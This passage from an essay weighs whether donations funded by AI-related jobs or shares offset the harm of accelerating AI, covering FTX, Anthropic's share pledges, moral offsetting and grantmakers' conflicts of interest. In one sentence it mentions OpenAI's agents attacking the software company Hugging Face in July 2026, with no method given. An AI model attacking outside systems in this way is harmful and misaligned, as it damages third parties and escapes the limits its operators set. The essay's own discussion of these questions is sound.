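Quality compares her grants with typical safety grants. Delay is the fraction of a gift's value that remains if it arrives late. Endorsement is the harm her example or reputation does, measured in dollars of spending on faster AI. It could be $1 million for a well-known safety researcher who works for an accelerationist, which is what her name was worth to a political campaign in the previous section. The table uses $10,000 for the generic institution, in case a few people follow her into similar jobs and don't donate.

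| Change | Limit, generic institution | Limit, accelerationist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.5 |
| Her grants do half as much good | 15 | 0.75 |
| Delay costs 40% of their value | 18 | 0.9 |
| The money has a 70% chance of arriving | 21 | 1.05 |
| Endorsement adds $10,000 or $1 million | 15 | 0.25 |
| All four | 3.2 | 0.05 |

The first three problems together reduce the $300,000 to the equivalent of $63,000. Endorsement matters most for the well-known researcher, who would have to give an extra $1.8 million a year to bring the accelerationist's limit back to 1.5. An unknown analyst can ignore the endorsement row.

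### FTX and the chance of payment

Sam Bankman-Fried was for several years the most famous example of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate the pay. As a student he considered working for an animal charity, but MacAskill suggested that he might do more good by earning money. Bankman-Fried joined Jane Street, where he reportedly gave away about half of his salary. He then founded the trading firm Alameda Research and the crypto exchange FTX, and said he would give away almost everything he made.

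He also thought a donor should take far bigger risks than someone saving for herself, because a charity can still do a lot of good with its thousandth million. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he was willing in principle to keep accepting a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so ten in a row raise it by 22%, but the world has only about a 0.1% chance of surviving all ten.

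FTX put $500 million into Anthropic at a valuation of $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). This was a primary investment, meaning the money went to Anthropic itself. The shares carried no votes, so the purchase is hard to defend as a way to influence the company. Any benefit for AI safety had to come mostly from donating the gains.

Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for such gifts was the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and hoped to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. In November, customers tried to withdraw their deposits and FTX couldn't pay, because Alameda had used much of the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Some recipients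 had already hired people or turned down other offers.

Even charities that had received their money couldn't be sure of keeping it. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover gifts that a company made in the two years before it failed, if the company was insolvent when it made them, because it got nothing of value in return. Effective Ventures, the charity group that then included 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back all of the roughly $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million grant. A charity that has already spent such a grant has to repay it with other donors' money, which can leave less for later safety work than if the charity had never received the grant.

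The estate then sold the Anthropic shares. By early 2024 the stake was about 7.8% of the company, according to ABI, a body for bankruptcy professionals. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* lists 24 buyers, including an Abu Dhabi investment company that paid $500 million and Jane Street, which paid $100 million. The estate sold the rest later that year for roughly $450 million, and the proceeds went towards repaying customers and other creditors.

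The first sale brought in about $30 a share, or $3 adjusted for Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in 2026. At the listing price of $83, the shares in that sale would be worth about $24.5 billion. The buyers have made an enormous profit, but they have no obligation to spend any of it on AI safety.

Anthropic got FTX's $500 million at the start and kept it, but the donations depended on FTX surviving. If other investors would have supplied four fifths of the money, FTX added $100 million to AI development. If a dollar of good safety grants offsets a dollar of added AI funding, making up for that would have taken $100 million in such grants, probably more than the Future Fund's AI grants that survived the bankruptcy.

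FTX failed because of fraud, a risk that an honest analyst doesn't run. If she donates part of her salary each month, the chance that the money is actually given is close to 100%. A plan to donate from a hedge fund stake in ten years is less certain, even if the donor is completely honest, as the investors who joined Situational Awareness just before July 2026 discovered.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

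Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and about half of its staff take part in a donation programme. The company adds its own shares to what the staff give and has put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. The table gives approximate values at the listing price, based on figures in Canelakes (2026) and *'Voluntary, revocable'* and on estimates by TechCrunch.

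| Source | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When large gifts could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding | Partly around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Depends on staff following through | Spring 2027 for most |
| Company matching | $46 billion | Anthropic has reserved the shares | When staff give theirs |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The fund already has the shares | No timetable |

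The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus describes it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much, or to whom. A historian of philanthropy quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* thinks few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

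Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees donate, and one for each that newer staff donate. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* dates the lower match to offer letters from 17 May 2024. An early employee who gives $100,000 of shares therefore gets charity $400,000. But Anthropic's other shareholders pay for the match, because new shares make each existing one worth a little less. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* reports that about 20% of the company is now dedicated to public benefit, including earlier pledges. So roughly $60,000 of the $300,000 match comes out of shares already meant for good causes, and the employee's gift adds about $340,000 for charity.

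thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees also receive special shares in return, with votes on certain company matters almost entirely in proportion to what they pledge. The votes have no cash value.

Some gifts have already gone through. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares that staff donated in August 2026, and in October it handed over about 28 million non-voting shares. Those shares are about a twentieth of the more than 550 million it has reserved for pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

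The listing gives donors a market where they can eventually sell their shares. Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the founders face restrictions for up to a year, though both periods could end sooner depending on when the company reports its results. Until then, the value of the promises rises and falls with the share price. Everything in the table except the founders' pledges was worth about $136 billion at $83 a share, and would be worth nearly $200 billion at the price on 3 December.

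Waiting has sometimes made gifts much larger. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for existing holders to sell shares at the equivalent of $25.91 each. Someone who sold then and donated the cash gave less than a third of what the same shares would have raised at the listing price. Giving early was still better if a dollar donated to AI safety in April did more than 3.2 times as much good as one donated after the listing. That might be true of a gift to a young research group that would otherwise have closed, but probably not of one to a large charity with healthy reserves.

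Even after donors give their shares away, a charity may wait years for the money. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later. American law doesn't require these funds to pay out anything each year.

Much of the money may also go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's first large commitments include $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI. These may be good causes, but they do little to prevent extinction or loss of control. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is more relevant to those risks. The Public Benefit Fund can't pay for political donations or lobbying, which some donors consider the most useful safety spending.

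Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei explained the founders' pledge as a response to the danger that AI will concentrate too much wealth in a few hands. The founders haven't presented it mainly as an offset for AI risk. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that more of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism.

If the founders gave a tenth of their $112 billion to AI safety, they would donate $11.2 billion. Computing commitments are roughly $800 billion by thezvi's estimate, so the gifts would make up for all of that spending only if *h* were below 0.014. If competitors would have used three quarters of the computing power anyway, the limit rises to 0.056. Both limits are well below the analyst's 30 because the founders give from the profits of a company that spends far more on AI than they could donate.

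### What a safety dollar is worth

Nobody has measured how much each dollar of safety funding reduces AI risk, and the available estimates are mostly careful guesses. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), assumed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published models that estimate how many years of good research a training programme produces per dollar. A donor could use these to choose between two programmes, but they don't show how much a year of research reduces the risk.

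Still, the Greaves and MacAskill assumption can be compared with an estimate of the harm. If a year of AI progress again costs the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, the exchange rate is

*h* = (share of the risk that a year's delay removes ÷ 725) ÷ (share of the risk that $1 billion of safety work removes)

The total risk cancels out, so two people who agree on the two shares should use the same rate, even if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 50%.

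| Share of risk removed by $1 billion of safety work | *h* if a year's delay removes 10% of the risk | *h* if it removes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 1.4 | 4 |

With Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1%, the analyst could work for either client and do far more good than harm, even if three or four things went wrong. If the figure is 0.01%, her donations still easily outweigh the harm of working for the generic institution. But they barely outweigh the harm of working for the accelerationist client in the best case, and they fall short if anything goes wrong.

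The rate would also be higher if the extra spending relieved a bottleneck or went to politics. If a dollar of campaign money speeds up AI as much as $6 of ordinary AI spending, as guessed earlier, every figure in the table would be six times as high for that money.

Another way to estimate the rate starts from the size of the two budgets. Philanthropic spending on AI safety was probably somewhat over $100 million in 2024. Suppose it has since grown to $500 million a year, which is still one dollar for every $1,450 that the four companies invest. If each doubling of a budget has the same effect as the last, an extra dollar matters much more in the smaller one:

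*h* = (harm of doubling AI spending ÷ good of doubling safety spending) × (500 million ÷ 725 billion)

For *h* to reach 1.5, doubling AI spending would have to do more than 2,000 times as much harm as doubling safety spending does good. That seems unlikely, which is the best reason to think safety donations can outweigh the harm from a modest contribution to capability growth.

The advantage shrinks as the field gets more funding. If new donors raised safety spending to $10 billion a year, each extra dollar would do a twentieth as much good, and doubling AI spending would need to be only about 110 times as harmful to offset the donations. Good projects may run out sooner than the formula implies, because a field can't produce experienced researchers as fast as donors can give money. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press,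 in the report carried by KSL, that deploying philanthropic money is hard.

A more basic doubt, which Tallinn has about his own giving, is whether safety grants help at all. In 2017 Coefficient Giving granted OpenAI $30 million, largely to gain influence over its approach to safety. OpenAI went on to start the commercial race in chatbots. Christiano and other safety researchers developed a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, partly to keep the systems doing what people want. The method also made chatbots much more useful, which attracts investment.

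Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of doing the good the analyst hopes for and a 40% chance of doing half as much harm. On average it achieves 40% of the good she hoped for, so her limits fall from 30 and 1.5 to 12 and 0.6. If good and harm are equally likely and equally large, no amount of giving is enough. She can reduce this risk by avoiding grants likely to make AI systems more capable, including some work on reliability. But advocacy can backfire too, for example by persuading a government to race.

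An analyst who wants the well-paid job will find it easy to believe the low rates in the table. At a rate of 0.014, an extra $300,000 of donations would offset the harm from more than $21 million of spending on faster AI, enough to justify almost any finance job. There is reason to distrust such a convenient conclusion, especially when nobody can check the rate it depends on. It would be more prudent to take only jobs where the donations still outweigh the harm at a rate of 1 or more.

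### Preventing one's own harm or helping someone else

Some philosophers think the analyst shouldn't take a harmful job even if her donations would do more good than the job does harm. 80,000 Hours thinks that taking a seriously harmful job for the sake of a greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases. It gives weight to people's rights, the chance that the person's moral theory is wrong, and the practical dangers of bad reasoning and lost trust. MacAskill's defence of morally controversial careers is more permissive, but he doesn't defend fraud or serious violations of people's rights.

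Thomas Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* (2019) examines whether a good act can cancel a bad one, much as people offset carbon emissions. One of his examples is a meat eater who donates to an animal welfare charity. A strict utilitarian has little use for the idea, and would tell the analyst to make the same donation without doing any harm if she could. Offsetting matters more to people who think they mustn't harm others but needn't always do the most good possible.

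For them, it matters a lot whether the good act prevents the harm or makes up for it elsewhere. The philosopher John Broome defended carbon offsets in *Climate Matters* (2012) because they can prevent the harm. If someone emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and pays to keep another tonne out of the air, the atmosphere contains no more than before, so her emissions harm nobody. MacAskill made a similar point in *Doing Good Better* (2015), and contrasted carbon offsetting with the case of an adulterer who pays another couple to stay faithful. The payment may save a marriage, but it does nothing for the betrayed spouse. He thought offsetting meat eating was closer to the adulterer's case, because the animals that benefit aren't the ones the donor eats.

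AI safety donations are more like carbon offsets if the harm in question is extinction, because the analyst's work slightly raises everyone's risk of dying and her grants lower the same people's risk. The match isn't perfect, since her work might worsen a race between developers while her grant reduces the danger of AI-designed diseases. But a person is still safer if their overall risk of dying in an AI catastrophe falls, whatever form the catastrophe would have taken.

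Other harms don't work this way. If faster AI costs a translator her job, research on loss of control won't bring it back. Paying to retrain her would compensate her, and giving the same money to a food bank in San Francisco would help someone else. Most of the gifts Anthropic has announced so far either compensate people for harm or help others, so they don't cancel whatever risk of catastrophe the company creates, though they may be fair uses of its wealth.

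FTX shows that compensation may not undo a wrong even when the victims get their money back. Its bankruptcy plan promised most customers more than their accounts had been worth in November 2022, partly because of its stake in Anthropic. But bitcoin had risen to several times its November 2022 price of about $17,000, so customers who wanted their coins back had still lost out. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, the judge compared him to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and repays it, and said such a thief wouldn't deserve a shorter sentence.

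### Risking people's lives without asking them

Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity consider a closer case in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), where one act puts people at a risk that would be too high on its own and a second act reduces their risk by the same amount. They conclude that pairing the two can sometimes, but not always, make the whole course of conduct permissible.

A driver who speeds past a school can't excuse it by paying for a safer crossing across town, because different children bear the risk. Paying for a crossing at the same school wouldn't excuse her either, since she could have done that and driven slowly. The analyst has a stronger case because her grants protect the people her work endangers, and she couldn't have given the extra $300,000 without the job. A billionaire who could fund the same grants from other wealth can't use them to justify an AI investment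 in the same way.

The objection about consent is that nobody may put other people's lives at risk for money and then decide for them that a donation makes up for it. Under the earlier assumption for the saver with listed shares, $200,000 of spending on faster AI raises each person's chance of dying by about 3 in a billion, which adds up to an expected 22 deaths worldwide. We would still call someone a murderer if she killed 22 people and then paid a charity to save 100.

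One reply is that people accept small risks from one another all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and we allow driving because the risk to each person is tiny and nearly everyone benefits. Unlike the murderer, who picks out people who will certainly die, the analyst slightly changes everyone's risk of death, and lowers it overall if her donations work. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption and a 10% risk of catastrophe, her $300,000 lowers each person's chance of dying by about 3 in 10 million, around 100 times as much as her work raises it, so everyone would have reason to agree if she asked them.

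But nobody has agreed, and some would refuse. They might doubt her figures, distrust the charities she picks, or think a person shouldn't get rich from work she believes is dangerous. This last objection is weaker if she lives on what she would have earned elsewhere, as Sophie does in MacAskill's example, and stronger if she keeps $1 million a year and donates $300,000. Other people would also bear most of the harm from her mistakes. If the grants achieve nothing, she still keeps her salary, while 8 billion people bear the extra risk.

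Consent can't be an absolute requirement, because people who slow AI down haven't asked everyone either. Some patients would rather accept a small risk of catastrophe than wait another year for a treatment that AI might help discover. Someone who objects on grounds of consent can reply that failing to speed up a cure is different from adding to a danger, and many moral theories treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it.

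On a view like that, the analyst could still offset a small, uncertain contribution to a risk that everyone shares, provided she leaves a wide margin for error. She has that margin at a generic institution, where her limit is 30 and stays above 3 even after accounting for all four problems in the first table. With the accelerationist, she has almost no margin. Someone who thinks the job makes her a participant in the client's campaign won't accept donations as an excuse, just as we wouldn't excuse someone for helping an arsonist because she also gives to the fire brigade.

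## Grantmakers and researchers who hold AI shares

The analyst in the last section gives away her own pay, so if her job has made her too fond of AI companies, the damage is mostly limited to her own donations. A grantmaker with the same bias could misdirect money that a whole field depends on.

Much of AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker Moskovitz and Tuna fund. It has conceded that it supplies a large share of the field's philanthropic money, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that the grantmaker was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Several people who founded or led it have close ties to Anthropic, and critics claim these ties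 make it unwilling to fund anyone who wants to stop or slow AI companies.

### Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic

Moskovitz says he invested in Anthropic's first funding round to promote safety. He attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. A spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna said they had moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling them, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Tuna said they also wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest" (Forbes India, *Change agents*). The stake would have been worth billions by the time of the listing.

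The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who decides when it sells the shares or whether Moskovitz and Tuna still choose where the money goes.

The other main tie is through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy and led it for years. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal and stayed until 2021, the year his wife helped to found Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who led much of Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, then sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

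Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will use as its models become more powerful. In February 2026 he led a rewrite of the policy. According to Semafor, the new version dropped a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. At least one other senior Open Philanthropy staff member has left for Anthropic.

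While still a grantmaker, Karnofsky said that his wife had pledged most of her Anthropic shares to charity, but none of her OpenAI shares. He said he regularly mentioned this conflict of interest at the start of meetings. He also believed that nearly everything he argued for would lower the value of those shares, but didn't expect everyone to find this reassuring.

### What the critics say it won't fund

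PauseAI campaigns for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reports. Other critics say that Coefficient Giving steered talented people towards testing AI models and drafting voluntary company policies, both of which assume that the companies will keep building. They also say it discouraged people who wanted to warn politicians bluntly about extinction. One critic is more worried by its staff's friendships with people at Anthropic than by the money.

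The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, seems to fit the accusation. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI about $7.7 million in 2020, when the institute mainly did technical research. MIRI later argued for a worldwide halt, and by 2024 one critic believed it could no longer get a grant.

But the same critic also thought Open Philanthropy was protecting its reputation and Moskovitz's standing in the Democratic Party by avoiding groups that seemed odd, controversial or right-wing. He said it had also stopped funding courses in clear thinking and research on enhancing human intelligence, neither of which threatens the value of AI shares. If he is right about those decisions, Anthropic can't be the whole reason for the other rejections.

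Tallinn's giving also suggests that owning AI shares doesn't by itself stop a donor from funding people who want to halt AI development. He probably owns more of Anthropic than Moskovitz and Tuna ever did, but in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives, offered to match up to $1.6 million of donations to MIRI. But Tallinn has no spouse or former colleague in Anthropic's leadership, so his example is weak evidence of how personal ties affect giving.

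### The replies and the record

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said the organisation didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that AI companies shouldn't necessarily be left to regulate themselves.

Coefficient Giving's grants partly support him. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. OpenAI later brought in Redwood to help analyse how its agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. Coefficient Giving has also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliate co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

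These grants show that Coefficient Giving will pay for scrutiny of AI companies and has supported a group close to people who lobby for regulation. They don't fully answer the criticism from Elmore, who wants to stop the companies. Redwood has done joint research with Anthropic, and an investigation of OpenAI doesn't threaten Anthropic's shareholders. According to Forbes India, Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago, long before the institute called for a pause.

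On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down and stop racing, an awkward statement for an early investor to make. Large grants to groups working for a slowdown would be stronger evidence that he means it.

Coefficient Giving could also come to depend on Anthropic through donations. It now takes money from outside donors, and Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives. Anthropic's staff have promised billions to charity. If they supplied a third of Coefficient Giving's budget, it could lose a great deal of funding by angering them, whatever happened to Moskovitz's shares.

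### How a stake could bias a grant

People who hold AI shares lose money if a law slows AI, even one they might otherwise support. Each of Anthropic's founders owns more than $20 billion of its shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Suppose a founder has $20 billion in shares, plans to keep a fifth, and has promised the rest to charity. If strict regulation cut the price by a tenth, the shares she plans to keep would lose $400 million in value and those promised to charity would lose $1.6 billion.

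The promise lowers her personal loss by 80%. But if she looks forward to funding malaria nets or safety research for decades, she could mind losing the $1.6 billion as much as losing her own money. One critic asked which effective altruist wouldn't want to be able to give away a billion dollars.

This version of the bias is hard to spot because part of the reasoning is sound. Suppose a donor has $1 billion in AI shares, all promised to charity, and is considering a $5 million grant to a campaign for a law to slow AI. She thinks the grant would raise the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, and that the law would cut the value of her shares by 30%. The grant then costs her future giving

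0.01 × 0.3 × $1 billion = $3 million

on average, so its total cost to charity is $8 million. She isn't wrong to notice the extra $3 million, since it could have paid for something useful.

But the law would cost her money in the future where AI progresses more slowly, and the case for mission hedging is that safety money does less good there. If a dollar does a third as much good in that future, the lost $3 million is worth only $1 million, and the grant costs $6 million in total. A donor who uses the full $8 million overstates the cost by a third and might turn down a grant that she should make, given her own beliefs. A foundation that holds AI shares as a hedge therefore takes on this bias too, unless someone without a stake in the shares checks its decisions.

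Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer removed their personal profit, but it removed this second bias only if they no longer control the money or care how much there is. The nonprofit would have removed more of the bias by selling the shares quickly. But if it kept them, it gained billions of dollars for charity that it would have given up by selling.

Researchers at AI companies face the same difficulty. One proposal is to pay safety staff in cash instead of shares, so that they can report a danger without making themselves poorer. Critics point out that if the cash were worth less than the shares, it would push people towards capabilities work. One Anthropic employee considered irrevocably giving up his shares, but decided that they didn't affect his judgement much and that the good he could do with them was worth the risk. He may be right about himself, but a biased person would probably say the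 same thing.

### Drug studies and jars of coins

Medicine has the best evidence that financial ties change conclusions. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often as the others and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

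The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies were, if anything, better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. But a company can influence the result in other ways, such as comparing its drug with a weak rival or not publishing disappointing studies. Some of the gap may also arise without any such influence, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

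An organisation that tests AI models could similarly produce flattering results without falsifying anything, by choosing tests that the model is likely to pass. But the effect may not be the same size among grantmakers, because a drug company often designs the study it pays for, while a grantmaker's shares affect only which applications she finds convincing. Her bias would also be harder to detect, because funders rarely publish the applications they reject. To measure it, a funder could have reviewers with no ties to AI companies score the same applications, then check whether the grantmaker turned down more of those that threatened the value of her shares.

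The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked people to guess how much money was in several jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who had examined the jars up close, sent them written advice. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if the guess was high. Only some of the people advised by the second group learned about the incentive.

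| How advisers earned more | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

People who were told about their adviser's conflict of interest guessed $6 below the advice, compared with $3 below for people who weren't told. But advisers gave advice that was $4 higher when the conflict was disclosed, so the guesses still went up. The people who were told earned less, and their advisers earned more. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount the advice, or because exaggerating felt fair once people had been warned.

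A researcher whose application Coefficient Giving rejects has the same problem as the guessers. She may know about its links with Anthropic, but even a perfectly honest disclosure can't show her how much those links affected the decision.

The experiment involved strangers who had no reputation to protect, so disclosure might work better for a grantmaker whom people watch for years. The advisers also couldn't avoid the conflict. In a later set of experiments, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose, and those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. Tuna's account of why the couple gave up their Anthropic shares fits this finding. The main benefit of disclosure may therefore be that it makes people uncomfortable about holding the shares at all.

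### AI employees who asked for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow AI development, as Bloomberg reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt to pace tech growth* (2026). Many of them probably held shares or options in their employers, which suggests that owning shares doesn't determine people's opinions.

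This is good evidence that a stake doesn't stop everyone from speaking, but it can't show how many people stayed silent because of their stake. The companies employ tens of thousands of people, and some who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter. Asking for the means to slow down also doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

Signing a letter costs an employee far less than selling her shares. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its shares, NPR reports. If that total includes the founders, the other employees average about $17 million each. Suppose the letter raised the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point, and a slowdown would cut the share price by a tenth. The letter would then cost an average employee $17,000 in expectation, but her own signature, one of 1,100, would account for only about $15. If she sold her shares and they later rose by half, she would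 miss out on $8.5 million.

Transformer reported that buyers struggled to find willing sellers when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. This means staff still had a financial stake when they signed, but it isn't proof of greed, because some may have been keeping their shares to donate.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety concerns. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, meaning before he had the right to keep them. Leaving costs more than signing, so his resignation is stronger evidence of independence than any signature, though he is only one person.

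### Rules for officials

American federal law treats financial conflicts much more strictly than most funders do. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials in the executive branch from taking part in a particular government matter if they know it would affect their finances. A spouse's shares count as the official's own. The statute doesn't apply to the president, the vice-president or members of Congress.

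An official can own up to $15,000 of a listed company's shares and still work on a decision about that company, such as a contract. For a rule that affects a whole industry, the limit is $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them. Diversified funds don't count toward these limits. So an official with $20,000 of Nvidia shares could help write safety rules for the chip industry but couldn't negotiate a contract with Nvidia. Someone with Karnofsky's family ties couldn't do either without special permission.

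The law lets the appointing official give this permission, called a waiver, after deciding that the stake is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, got a waiver for each subject. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had first sold more than $200 million of related assets. But the New York Times, in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), counted 708 technology investments he had kept, at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. Sacks' spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and the job had cost him money.

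His case shows the weakness of a rule that the government can waive for its own appointees. But the government process had one advantage over private philanthropy: the waivers were public documents, so journalists could compare them with what he owned.

### Rules for grantmakers and evaluators

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The organization's lawyers then recommend a remedy, ranging from telling the other decision-makers to taking the person off the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. Taken literally, this rule would also stop them from selling shares they already own, which would leave the conflict in place.

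The public summary of the policy covers staff but doesn't mention the holdings of the donors whose money they give away. A grantmaker with a small stake in Anthropic might therefore have to recuse themselves, while a donor with a stake worth billions could still set the overall strategy.

Stepping aside also has drawbacks. The Alignment Research Center and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and assesses their developers, reportedly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of close personal ties between people at the organisations. They raised money from other safety donors instead, which left less for the rest of the field and made it more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

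METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Beth Barnes, its founder, once said that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. By November 2026, METR couldn't accept donations made by or at the direction of any employee of a frontier AI company. It also takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests.

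Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues by contrast in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in older industries. Company auditors are paid this way, and fees can free an evaluator from depending on a few donors. But the Cochrane review gives reason to be wary of company-funded research, and an evaluator that wants a second contract has an incentive to be lenient in its first report.

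| Who | What the rule restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US executive officials | Work on matters that affect their own or their spouse's finances | Small holdings, diversified funds and waivers |
| Coefficient Giving staff | Grants where they have a conflict; trading in listed companies on a restricted list | The donors' holdings |
| METR | Money from AI companies and donations from their employees | Free model access; donors who own AI shares |
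| Tarbell, which publishes Transformer | Money from frontier AI companies and, for now, their employees | Grants from Coefficient Giving |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies | – |

In March 2026, Transformer found no published policies on donations from AI company employees at the Center for AI Safety, MIRI or FAR AI, another safety research group. With billions of dollars in gifts from Anthropic's staff on the way, these groups would find it easier to write a policy before a large offer arrives than after.

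METR has kept its access to the companies despite its strictness. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR recently found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which had promised to pace its work, though it may have pleased shareholders. Companies can still refuse access after a damaging report, and rules about donations cannot prevent that.

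METR's ban on money from AI company employees does not exclude every donor with a stake in AI companies. METR's supporters include individuals from Jane Street, one of the buyers of FTX's Anthropic shares, and it has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of that fund's giving, could lose far more than most Anthropic employees if a METR report hurt the company's share price.

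A practical approach, modeled on the federal rules, would be to ignore donors' small and diversified holdings and look closely at large ones. An evaluator could ask its biggest donors what fraction of their wealth is in the companies it assesses, publish the answers, and turn down money from anyone above a limit set in advance. A retired teacher with an index fund could then give freely, while Tallinn would probably have to sell some of his Anthropic shares first. Banning every donor who owns AI shares would be less practical and go too far, since anyone with an ordinary index fund owns some.

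## Rules of conduct for safety-aligned funds and advisers

A grantmaker whose shares might bias a decision can leave it to a colleague, but a fund manager who worries about AI can't do the same, because her worry bears on nearly every trade an AI fund makes. She needs to decide in advance what she will and won't do, within the limits set by the law on how managers treat their clients.

### What a manager owes the client

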